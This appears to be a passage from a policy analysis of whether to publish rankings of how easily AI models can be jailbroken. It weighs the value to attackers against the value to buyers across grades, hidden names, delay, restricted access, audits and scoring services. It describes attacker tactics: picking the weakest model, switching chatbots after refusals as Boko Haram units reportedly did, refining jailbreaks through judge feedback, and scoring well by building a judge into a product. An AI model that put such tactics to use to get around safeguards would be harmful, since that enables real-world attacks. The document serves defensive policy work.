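The calculation also treats the four models as interchangeable, but an easily jailbroken model is a useful target only if it can do what the attacker wants. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks reflects this. According to Tom's Hardware, the most important of its four scores measures the capability an attacker gains, and that score is zero if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do. For example, an attacker gains little from a model's help in flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline if they can already buy that service on the black market.

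The same reasoning limits the value of a ranking to an attacker. The model that matters is the least resistant one that is good enough for the task, and it may rank well above the bottom of the list. If a freely available open-weight model is good enough, the attacker has no reason to jailbreak a closed one, and the order of the closed models is irrelevant.

There is some evidence that the easiest models to jailbreak are often the less capable ones. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models. The three smallest, with at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had an average resilience gap of about 21 points, compared with 7.57 for all eight. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers call the result tentative. Size is also only a rough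 guide to capability. But if the pattern holds, many models at the bottom of a long, mixed ranking will have little information useful to an attacker, and an attacker who simply picks the last one will often gain little.

FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't have this built-in protection because it covers only the flagship models of four leading developers, so even the lowest-ranked model is one of the most capable its developer sells. A short ranking of flagships is therefore a better list of targets than a long ranking of all models, unless the long one includes capability scores.

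### The reply that attackers already know

Publishers can reply that serious attackers already know which models are weak. Two months before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Help Net Security named several of the models in Cisco's conversation tests, with attack success rates from about 8% to 88%. Attackers can also try a few models themselves. If they already know which are weak, withholding names would mostly keep that information from buyers.

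Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard is a partial answer, since it covers facts that are already public. A price of $58 is much easier to remember and repeat than a percentage in a technical report, and it may reach people who would never have looked for this information.

The reply that weak models are already known supports publication only if attackers learn which models are weak more easily than buyers do. If buyers already knew too, a ranking would have little value for anyone. It is plausible that attackers learn more easily, since they discover weak models by attacking them, while a buyer who has never attempted a jailbreak has to rely on someone else's test.

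## The case for publishing less: grades, hidden names, delay and restricted access

Instead of publishing a full ranking with names or nothing at all, a publisher can replace scores with grades, leave out the models' names, wait until developers have fixed the weaknesses, show the details only to vetted readers, or report to a regulator rather than the public. Each option withholds some information from attackers, but most also withhold it from buyers. This section starts with the MLCommons benchmark because MLCommons has explained its choices in unusual detail.

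### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from seven developers, including Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They chose the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, taking at most one per developer in each of two size classes. They left out closed models, partly because the companies' terms may forbid this kind of testing and partly to control who keeps copies of the prompts.

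The test covers eleven hazards, including violent crime, hate, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons (those that can kill many people at once). The team tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely, which showed that the requests could produce harmful content. Among those, it preferred requests that most models had handled safely, because an attack can only be tested where there is a safeguard to defeat. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests for each hazard, or 264 in all.

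The team tested each model on every request, both in plain form and wrapped in attacks. They prepared twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the automated judge couldn't assess it properly. The judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helped someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale made an answer unsafe.

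Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The rise was steepest for the hazards that models had handled best. The rate for violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and the rate for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. The rate for sexual content, which started highest, fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues reason that attacks have the most refusals to undo on the hazards that models refuse most often.

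MLCommons names all eight models and gives each one an overall grade and a resilience gap. It publishes results by hazard and by type of attack only as averages across the eight, so an attacker can see which model did worst overall but not which one to use for a particular kind of harm. It also withholds the wrapped prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks.

MLCommons left the models' names out of version 0.5, released in October 2025. It called this version a draft release for validating the method, but in introducing it also argued that "strong, quantitative transparency supports better AI for everyone". For version 1.0, MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice and published a model's name only if its licence allowed it, which all eight licences did.

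Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be and whether the content had any lawful use. They also asked whether attackers lacked mainly information or mainly materials, and how skilled the likely attackers were.

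Indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation received the closest scrutiny. MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average across all models for indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and the need for specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people from building such weapons. It plans to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation in later versions, even though this is the only hazard whose content has no lawful purpose, because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to such exploitation.

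The difference is whether any group of defenders can use the numbers. The paper identifies no such group for weapons, though a government deciding which developer to press for better safeguards seems to qualify. The restriction also protects a model only if nobody else publishes results for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes how well safeguards hold against chemical and biological misuse for each of 54 models.

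### A condition about accuracy

MLCommons also adopted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't provide them, so it withholds individual models' results for all eleven hazards, including the less dangerous ones.

One reason is the small number of requests. The 3.65% starting rate for weapons comes from seven unsafe answers out of 192, an average of less than one per model. Each model received only 24 plain requests per hazard, so a single answer changes its rate by about four percentage points.

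The other reason is the judge's errors. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, so nobody can use them to correct the published figures or put reliable margins around them. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every answer were safe, and this one reported 18.65%. The answers that people labelled were probably much harder to judge than most.

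Margins of error would be fairer to developers and more useful to buyers, but they wouldn't make the results less useful to attackers. MLCommons intends to publish individual results by hazard and by type of attack, except those for weapons, once it can measure them well enough. This delays some of the most sensitive information until it is accurate, when attackers would most want it.

### Grades and pass marks

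The MLCommons grades run from Excellent to Poor. A model earns Excellent if at most one answer in a thousand is unsafe. The other grades compare its unsafe rate with that of a reference model. Very Good means at most half the reference rate, and Poor means at least three times the reference rate. MLCommons publishes the resilience gaps next to the grades, so little is hidden. The grades are mainly meant to make the comparison more reliable, because errors that the judge makes equally on every model partly cancel out.

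Grades can also stay the same despite small mistakes in testing. After the test, the team discovered that one of the eight models had helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look worse than it should. The team calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

Publishing grades hides more when the scores are left out. Timm and colleagues grade their cost estimates as Weak (below $500), Moderate ($500 to $5,000) or Strong (above $5,000). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both Weak, with median costs of $164 and $393, so a reader who saw only the grades couldn't tell which was cheaper to break.

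This protection depends on where the band boundaries are set. If the modelled attacker first tries each candidate attack on 20 requests instead of eight, Gemini's median cost rises to $667 and Grok's to $244. Gemini then moves up to Moderate, leaving Grok alone in the bottom band. If the attacker skips these initial trials, both models become Moderate. The order of the models is the same in every version, but the bands separate Gemini from Grok only in the 20-request version.

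A pass mark is the coarsest grade. Suppose FAR.AI had published only which of its four models passed its Minimal Standard, and two had failed. An attacker who divided the money evenly between the two failing models would pay, on average:

2 ÷ (1/$58 + 1/$278) ≈ $96

The table compares this with the earlier results for the full order and for no ranking at all.

| Published | Average cost, spreading money evenly | Chance of success with $100, spreading money evenly | Average cost, staying with one random model |
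|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $191 | 41% | at least $7,184 |
| Pass or fail | $96 | 65% | $168 |
| Full order | $58 | 82% | $58 |

In the first and last columns, the attacker spreads money or picks at random only among the models that the published result hasn't ruled out. For the attacker who spreads money, the full order saves $133 and the pass mark saves $95, or about 71% as much. For the attacker who picks one model and stays with it, the pass mark provides more than 98% of the full order's saving, since nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding the two strong models.

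When the passing models are almost impossible to break, a pass mark multiplies the first attacker's effort by the share of tested models that failed. Here two of the four failed, so the effort halves. If only one model fails, the pass mark is as useful to the attacker as the full ranking. If every model fails, it saves the attacker no effort, but it doesn't help a buyer choose either.

Still, the pass mark is a good trade-off for most buyers in this example. FAR.AI's results don't distinguish between the two passing models, so a buyer who chose either one would lose nothing by not seeing the scores, while the attacker would lose 29% of the saving.

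Some customers and developers would be worse off. A company with a long contract for a failing model would want to know how badly the model had failed. A developer that raised the cost of jailbreaking its model from $58 to $278 would still get a fail, with no public credit for the improvement. That weakens the competition to improve that supporters hope for.

A pass can also reassure people too much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's own test had found no universal jailbreak for that model. A dated score with a description of the test makes the test's limits clearer than the word "pass" does.

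### Why a useful grade always helps attackers

No choice of bands can avoid the problem completely. In the example, an attacker who spends a dollar at random across the four models has about a 1 in 191 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance is at most 1 in 14,200 on the two passing models, so it must be well above the average on the failing models, where it is 1 in 96.

If models with good grades are harder to break than average, the rest must be easier than average, and an attacker can see which they are. Grades would give attackers no information only if they didn't separate strong models from weak ones, which would also make them useless to buyers.

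A publisher can soften this by listing only the models that did well and not saying which others it tested. F5's top-ten table works roughly this way, as did 0DIN's original top five. Readers can't tell whether a missing model failed or was never tested. This hides a lot when dozens of models are available, but almost nothing when the test covers the flagships from four leading developers, because anyone can work out which are missing.

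To escape the arithmetic altogether, a publisher has to reach buyers without reaching attackers, or to publish only once the weakness has gone.

### Leaving out the names

In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported results for five language models without naming them. The public and lawmakers can learn from such results how well safeguards work in general, and developers can receive their own results privately. In the cost example, an attacker who learned that two of four unnamed models had failed would still face an average cost of $191, but might be encouraged to keep trying.

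But it wouldn't help a buyer choosing between the four. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object in *HELM Safety* that withholding the names limits the public's ability to interpret the results. They make a similar complaint about private tests by outside evaluators such as METR, because the wider research community can't corroborate them. For their own benchmark, the Stanford one that the Future of Life Institute drew on, they ran the same five tests on 24 named models.

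Kaiyom and colleagues worry about accountability because developers can choose which safety tests to report, and nothing ensures that the major models are all given the same ones. They cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Anonymous results do little to improve accountability, because customers and journalists can't ask the company that came last what it plans to do.

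There is little evidence that public pressure from a ranking makes low-ranked developers catch up, so hiding names may prevent fewer repairs than its critics fear. But a buyer who has to pick a model this month can't use a ranking without names.

Readers may also be able to work out hidden names. MLCommons chose its models by a published rule based on download counts and one hosting company's catalogue. If it had removed the names from version 1.0, a reader with those records from the right dates could have reconstructed most of the list. The paper also divides the models into three small ones and five large ones. If the worst result belonged to a small model, an attacker would have only three candidates to try.

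Developers can also reveal which anonymous results are theirs, and a company whose model did well has a strong incentive to do so. If the makers of the two strongest models FAR.AI tested identified themselves, readers would know that the weak results belonged to the other two, and the attacker would be back to paying $96. Names are more likely to stay hidden when the publisher tests many models, doesn't describe how it chose them, and gets the developers to agree not to identify themselves. Each of those precautions makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

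Published averages can also reveal an individual model's score. Suppose a publisher reports that eight models give unsafe answers to an average of 18% of weapons requests, then adds a ninth model and reports an average of 20%. If nothing else has changed, the ninth model's rate must be 36%, because (9 × 20) − (8 × 18) = 36. MLCommons plans to change its requests, attacks and judge in version 1.1, which would make this subtraction unreliable.

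### Waiting for a fix

A publisher can also tell the developer first and allow time for a repair before publishing the score. If the repair works, the published score no longer reflects a weakness that attackers can use. A buyer can still learn from it how well the developer tested its model before release, and how long the repair took.

Anthropic followed this order after a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Once the model was available again, the company published a detailed list of the cyber harms that its safeguards were and were not meant to stop.

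Delaying publication works better for a single jailbreak than for a ranking. A developer may be able to block one attack quickly, but its model may still be the weakest in the ranking afterwards. Timm and colleagues gave the companies early notice but published about two weeks after the second round of testing began. That may be long enough to correct mistakes and block particular attacks, but it is far too short to build the layered safeguards that the researchers say took the leading developers more than a year.

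Waiting a year to publish would make the ranking nearly useless to buyers. Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3 as the latest version between the two rounds of FAR.AI's study. By the time the weakest developers had caught up, few customers would still be choosing between the ranked models, and those who had chosen a weak one would have used it all year without a warning.

A publisher that promises to wait indefinitely for a repair also lets a developer stay out of the ranking by never fixing its model. A deadline would solve this, but the models still weak when it passed would belong to the slowest developers. Naming those models would give attackers a short list of targets likely to remain weak for some time.

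Delaying publication may not help with open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that have already been downloaded. Maple and colleagues say that publishers should consider whether a weakness can be patched, and that disclosure is especially risky when it can't. All eight models named in their own results are open-weight, so their case for publishing has to rest on the limited detail they give rather than on delay.

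### Full details for vetted readers

FAR.AI restricts access to information about attack methods but makes information about the targets public. A chart in its public report shows how much particular techniques raised the success rate, but identifies some of them only by number. The report prints two shortened examples of harmful answers, and FAR.AI gave the full versions privately to the companies concerned.

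Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers" can request the unredacted version by submitting a form with their name, organisation and intended use. A bank choosing a chatbot isn't on the list, but it can compare the models without seeing the attacks.

MLCommons also restricts its detailed evidence, including the prompts, answers, human labels and each model's results by hazard, to authorised auditors and researchers. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

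Restricting the ranking itself would be much harder. A publisher can probably verify a few dozen government offices and AI developers, but thousands of buyers need a ranking, and an attacker can run a company or work for one. A ranking of four models also fits in a text message, so one careless reader could make it permanently public. A large collection of attacks takes more effort to pass on, and it becomes less useful as developers block the attacks.

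Restricted access also gives the gatekeeper a lot of discretion. FAR.AI doesn't define an "established" researcher in its report or describe any way to appeal a refusal. A newcomer with a good reason to doubt the ranking might have trouble getting the evidence to test it. A publisher could also favour readers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and no outsider could tell.

Conflicts of interest make this concern harder to dismiss. MLCommons showed preliminary results and its proposed disclosure rules to working group members before publication. One of the paper's many authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models come from Google. These facts aren't evidence that anyone skewed the results, but readers without access to the underlying records have to trust the consortium on this, so the choice of auditors is very important.

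### Audits reported to an authority

Another option is to give named results to a public authority that can act on them. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should rely on preserved evidence and independent review rather than developers' own assurances. They suggest confidential appendices, secure evidence stores and third-party checks. An authority could receive all of this while the public learned only that an audit had taken place.

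This avoids the problem with grades because the authority can require the developer to strengthen a weak model, or keep it off the market until then, so it doesn't have to steer customers away. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, attackers could learn that it had a weakness, but they could no longer buy access to the model.

Getting weak models repaired or withdrawn could raise an attacker's costs far more than secrecy can. Hiding the order of FAR.AI's ranking raises the attacker's average cost from $58 to $191. If the two weak models became as hard to break as the strong ones, or left the market, the cost would rise to at least $14,200. The real gain would be smaller, because an attacker could still turn to open-weight models or to services outside the authority's reach. Even so, a publisher who has to choose between concealing weak models and getting them repaired should give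 repair far more weight.

The public can't see whether the authority running a confidential audit is doing its job. The authority may lack the staff to question a developer's evidence, or the political support to restrict a popular product. A company might also avoid the awkward questions from customers that a public ranking would have prompted. One remedy is for the authority to set public deadlines, keep the details private while developers make repairs, and then name those that miss the date. This would bring back some of the risk of a named list, but only for companies that had already refused a private chance to improve.

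### Rating jailbreaks instead of models

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework that would let developers compare weaknesses without ranking one another. According to Business Standard, it rates successful cyber jailbreaks so that organisations can identify the most serious and decide what to fix first. Tom's Hardware likens it to CVSS, which security teams already use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

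On the framework's four scales, the lowest and highest marks mean:

| | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated attack |
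| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the others can change it. A score of zero means that the developer's ordinary policies and security ratings should be enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

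Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity scale in July. Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped the Forum's version.

The framework is better suited to fixing models than to choosing which to buy. Buyers can't use a published rating to choose a product unless it names the model, but then attackers also learn that the model has a serious weakness, and perhaps that the method is easy to find. Developers and trusted researchers could avoid both problems by exchanging named ratings privately, but then the public would again have to trust them to act.

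The framework may also require a private ranking of models. According to Tom's Hardware, it measures capability gain against existing tools, including models with fewer safeguards. If one powerful model gives dangerous help easily, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected rival adds little and could score zero. The rival's developer might then treat its own weakness as less urgent. To apply the scale consistently, raters would have to know which capable models are easiest to break.

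## The case against a public scoring service

Someone could support public rankings and still oppose a public scoring service, because an attacker can keep asking a service new questions. The service runs a new test or makes a new judgement on each request, while a published table gives every reader the same aging results.

Some services score a whole model that the user uploads. A small company that has adapted an open-weight model could use one to find out how well the model's safeguards hold before release. But an attacker could upload twenty models from a hosting site and use the scores to rank them privately, even if the operator never published a ranking.

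Other services judge a single prompt or answer. Researchers use automated judges because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers by hand, and an attacker who makes many attempts has the same problem. The attacker can also use a judge's feedback to see whether a change to an attack helped. An exact score is better for this than a yes or no, because a rise from 20 to 30 out of 100 suggests progress even if the attack still fails.

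A service can also rescan live models on a schedule, as 0DIN does, without the user submitting anything. The main benefit to an attacker is being able to confirm that a weakness hasn't been fixed. FAR.AI's July table doesn't show whether a model near the bottom has improved since, but a scan from last week would. Buyers also want recent results so they can tell whether a model's weaknesses remain.

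### Scan4You and AVCheck

Malware authors have paid for this kind of feedback for years. Before releasing a malicious program, they can submit it to a counter-antivirus service, which runs the file through many antivirus programs, reports which ones detect it, and keeps the result from the antivirus companies.

Ruslans Bondars ran one such service, Scan4You, from at least 2009 until 2016, and it had thousands of users. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops, costing one retailer about $292 million. Another customer connected Scan4You to the malware toolkit Citadel through an API, so that Citadel's users could test their files from inside the toolkit. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers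 and led to over $500 million in fraud losses.

These figures cover all the damage from malware that Scan4You's customers tested or developed with its help. The department doesn't estimate how much damage those customers could have caused without the service. The case is good evidence that capable criminals valued the feedback, but weak evidence of how much harm the feedback added.

A jury convicted Bondars in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020). Judge Diaz, writing for the court, called anonymity Scan4You's "key feature", because other scanning services reported their results to antivirus companies. But the prosecution also showed that Bondars and his partner advertised on hacking forums, used Scan4You to develop their own malware, and discussed how to avoid attention from the authorities.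 The case therefore gives little guidance on the liability of a company that openly scores jailbreaks for researchers.

In May 2025, nine years after Scan4You stopped, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down a similar service, AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest in the world. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, they seized four web domains. Some belonged to related services that sold "crypting", which disguises malware from antivirus programs. Customers could therefore buy the disguise and test whether it worked through the same group of sites.

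The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. Investigators took the service's database, and SecurityWeek reports that email addresses and other data in it linked AVCheck to known ransomware groups. A service that promises discretion may still keep records that later identify its customers.

### What legitimate scanners did differently

VirusTotal also runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs. heise online's *Operation Endgame* calls AVCheck a "dark counterpart" to such sites. The main difference is that VirusTotal keeps every file, and legitimate scanners share data about uploads with the antivirus industry and tell users so. A malware author who tests a file there risks giving defenders a copy before the attack. Under its *Historic Privacy Policy*, VirusTotal also shared a coded identifier for each submitter, which helped defenders notice patterns without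 learning the person's name.

Sharing didn't keep all attackers away from VirusTotal, but a defender could watch the ones who used it. In a 2014 WIRED report, the researcher Brandon Dixon described tracking several hacking groups, two of them working for governments, as they used the site's feedback to refine their tools.

This openness also exposed honest users' data. According to CDRinfo's *Malware Samples Logged by VirusTotal Virus Scanner Could Be Used Cyber Attacks*, the security company Otorio found thousands of unprotected company files while studying malware logged by VirusTotal. Otorio's chief executive said some of them gave a blueprint for getting into a factory's production floor. A jailbreak service that shared every submission could likewise expose the confidential instructions a company gives its chatbot, or its customers' messages.

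VirusTotal restricted access in 2016, though mainly to stop companies from using the data without contributing any. The Register (2016) reported that a scanning company had to add its own scanner to the public site before receiving antivirus results through the API. New scanners also needed certification or an independent review. According to Silicon UK, some security experts warned that companies would lose access and be less able to protect their customers.

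### Where the comparison fails

Malware authors value private tests because they usually can't see a victim's defences, and because a failed attack may give antivirus companies a sample they can use to block the file elsewhere. Someone attacking a chatbot sees its answer immediately, so the chatbot provides most of the feedback that Scan4You sold. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can run the whole test privately. A public judge would mainly save the attacker time, and JailbreakBench's judge is already a freely downloadable model with published instructions.

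A service that passes users' prompts on to closed models is much more like Scan4You. The developer would see attacks coming from the service's account and might not know which user sent which one. Closing the account would also cut off honest users. The operator would be giving attackers the anonymity that made Scan4You attractive, even if nobody intended this. The operator could avoid the problem by telling the developer which prompts came from the same user.

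Sharing submitted jailbreaks might also help less than sharing malware samples does. An antivirus company can often block a file once it has a copy, but blocking the wording of one jailbreak leaves the underlying weakness in place.

### Should the test materials be open?

Anyone can build a scoring service if the prompts and the judge are public, even if no hosted service exists. *JailbreakBench*, by Chao and colleagues, argues for publishing them because earlier researchers had withheld prompts, used closed code, or relied on commercial models that later changed, so others could not repeat their results. Some public collections of jailbreaks had also gone offline. An archive lets someone rerun an old attack on a new defence and check whether the claimed improvement is real.

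Chao and colleagues think the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse because most attack code was already public, search engines could supply most of the information their test asked for, and developers could train models to resist the archived prompts. They also showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

The argument about search engines was reasonable in 2024 for a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviours. It is weaker now, because an attack that works on those requests may also get a much more capable model to help with something that isn't easy to look up. The argument that developers can train on the prompts is still good, but only if they do so.

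MLCommons objects that training on the prompts can raise a model's score without making it safer against anything else. Maple and colleagues therefore also withhold parts of their automated judge, including the models it uses, their instructions and its decision thresholds. They publish its scoring rules and error rates, so outsiders can see how often it is wrong but can't easily tune a product to score well.

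A developer with a copy of the judge could build it into its own product and block every answer that the judge would mark as unsafe, which would give the product a perfect score. The product might also be safer, since the judge would catch many harmful answers, but it would still give out the ones that the judge misses, and the test wouldn't detect them. JailbreakBench bars people from using its judge in the attacks or defences they submit, but this rule can't stop an attacker who never submits anything.

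The best evidence on how public tests lose their value comes from BenchRisk, a project that rates the reliability of benchmarks. Its paper, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), rates 26 popular benchmarks on several qualities, including longevity, which is protection against becoming unreliable over time. Scores run from 0, for a benchmark that has done nothing about the known risks, to 100, for one that has dealt with all of them. For longevity, 24 of the 26 scored 28 or less, and six of those scored 0. The two exceptions, neither of which is designed for outsiders to replicate, were MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, with 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, with 52.

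McGregor and colleagues reached these scores by expert judgement, not by measuring how long each benchmark lasted. They gave each possible failure a severity from 0 to 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, then multiplied the two. Unlimited testing by developers has a severity of 0.8. If the publisher restricts testing on demand, the likelihood falls by 70%, and the risk falls from 0.8 to:

0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24

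A public scoring service would give up this protection. The practical effect is uncertain because the 70% is also an estimate. The researchers compared longevity scores with models' progress on seven benchmarks and found the slowest improvement on ARC-AGI's private version, but they say the sample is far too small to support conclusions. JailbreakBench wasn't among the 26 benchmarks. There is also some overlap between the researchers and the people who built the benchmarks they judged. At least one of the researchers worked on AILuminate, and several later worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

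Even if the prompts are hidden, systems can become fitted to them when people can keep asking for scores. ARC-AGI's competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and its creators suspect that this happened with their hidden test. That is about seven evaluations a day, which a popular public service could easily exceed.

AILuminate compromises between open and secret materials by splitting its prompts, more than 24,000 in each supported language, into a public practice set and a private official set. Small developers can work on the practice set as often as they like, while the official score depends on prompts they haven't seen.

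### Who loses under each restriction

An operator could vet users before giving them accounts. This would keep out casual attackers and make banned accounts harder to replace. But, like restricting access to a ranking, it would be hardest on newcomers such as students and small developers. It would have little effect on large AI companies, which have their own testers.

Limits on the number of prompts also favour attackers in one important way, because an attacker can stop at the first success. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks among its 1,000 random attacks on Grok 4.5, and its first round used 40 prompts per attack. Suppose a service let each user send 1,000 prompts a month, enough for 25 attacks:

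| User's aim | Result with 1,000 prompts a month |
|---|---|
| Find one working attack when 63 in 1,000 work | about an 80% chance in the first month |
| Find one when 3 in 1,000 work | about a 7% chance in the first month |
| Check that none of the 1,000 attacks works | 40 months |

The limit best protects models that are already hard to break. It makes a thorough check nearly impossible for a small developer that depends on the service, and an attacker could get around it by using several accounts.

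Delaying the answers would do more to stop attackers from gradually improving their attempts. An attacker who needed 100 rounds of feedback, each building on the last, could finish in less than two hours if every answer took a minute. With a one-week delay, the same attack would take almost two years. But delay alone wouldn't stop someone who submitted 100 unrelated attempts at once. It would also hurt a small company trying to repair its model before a launch, because it too needs feedback after each change.

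Rounded scores, like published pass marks, hide small improvements from developers as well as attackers. Rounding also does little to hinder an attacker who only wants to know whether one attack works, since a yes or no is enough.

Logging gives investigators records to follow and still lets honest users get fast, exact results, but it reduces privacy. A company might have to reveal an unreleased product to the operator, or even to a competing model supplier. Attackers who want to avoid logging can look for a service that promises not to keep records, as malware authors did.

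A scoring service could let users test only their own systems, but ownership is hard to define. A firm that builds a chatbot on a rented model owns the chatbot but not the model. An attacker could rent the same model, build a simple chatbot on it, and claim to be testing their own product. The operator could prevent this by requiring the model developer's permission, but a developer with weak safeguards could refuse, and the firms that deploy its model could then not use the service to check it.

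With no public service, those firms would have to hire testers, run open-source tools themselves or rely on published rankings. A ranking usually covers the standard model, so it can't show how a firm's own instructions and filters change the result. Open-source tools can help with this, but an attacker can run them too, and no one else will have a log of that use.

A reasonable compromise for a small developer would be to have its own system tested a few times a year, with hidden prompts chosen by the service's operator and results reported late and in broad grades. This would give an attacker very little useful information. A firm choosing between other companies' models would still need a published comparison.

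## Do attackers choose the weakest model, and do they need a ranking to find it?

A ranking helps an attacker only if the attacker is willing to switch models after a refusal and has no easier way to find one that will answer. The best evidence on both conditions comes from former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria.

### Boko Haram's six chatbots

Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, published her findings on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the movement's two rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. The interviewees named six AI tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

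Both factions had set up units to run these tools. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. The units put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up, so a few trained people chose the models for everyone else. Foreign trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

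Those people did switch models. In a podcast discussion by Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026), *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*, Juelich said that members who met a refusal would "just pivot to a different model or system", and that this was why they had accounts with several providers. They also compared answers from different models and combined the useful parts. After a refusal, they also tried again from another account, according to ADF Magazine, and asked their outside trainers for help, according to HSToday.

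Someone can switch models after a refusal without looking for the weakest one, though. According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, Juelich found the group "platform agnostic", using the chatbots interchangeably. A group that cared only about weak safeguards could have settled on one provider and dropped the other subscriptions. Some of its questions, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, were unlikely to trigger any safeguard, so the group would have wanted the most useful answer. When it asked about explosives, a refusal gave it a good reason to switch, but Juelich didn't say on the podcast that the group had a favourite model for those requests.

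The study rests on interviews, "not server logs", as Dexter Ingram, a former head of the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, points out in *The Handler Was the App*. Google told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses too vague to result in misuse. The study also doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. These doubts matter more for whether chatbots made Boko Haram deadlier than for whether it switched between them. A former commander is likely to remember whether his unit used one chatbot or several, even though he may well be wrong about why a bomb was more powerful.

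The finding is less certain for other groups. Daniel Byman, a terrorism researcher at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards. But Tricia Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, said on the podcast that al-Shabaab in Somalia seemed to be behind Boko Haram in adopting AI. American air strikes had made the group wary of phones and the internet, and it was already busy learning to use drones.

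### The interviews describe an earlier generation of models

Press accounts differ on when Juelich held the interviews. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, while France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the most recent ones in mid-2025. The period the former members could describe matters more here. Juelich said on the podcast that it ran from 2023 to early or mid-2025, but eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report from the news agency AFP, says it ended in 2024 for all but one of them.

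FAR.AI launched its leaderboard at the end of July 2026, so the interviews can't show whether anyone in Boko Haram would have used it. They might have revealed use of an older ranking, since Haize Labs had one online in February 2024, but Juelich mentioned none on the podcast.

The gap in time also makes the study a poor guide to how much attackers would want a ranking now. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stronger safeguards in mid-2025, around or after the end of the period the former members described. A unit that could get what it wanted from any of six chatbots in 2024 might now find some of them much harder to jailbreak, and would have more reason to find out which ones were still easy to jailbreak.

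AI companies responded to the study by saying they had since improved their safeguards. Some have, but uneven improvement gives attackers a reason to switch to weaker models. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one provider don't make society safer if others don't care: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." She wants minimum standards across all providers, which is close to what FAR.AI proposes.

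### How much searching would a ranking save?

A group with several accounts can find a willing model by trying them all. Suppose it has accounts with six services and a request that only some of them will answer. If it tries the services in random order, the average number it has to try, counting the one that works, is:

(6 + 1) ÷ (number that would answer + 1)

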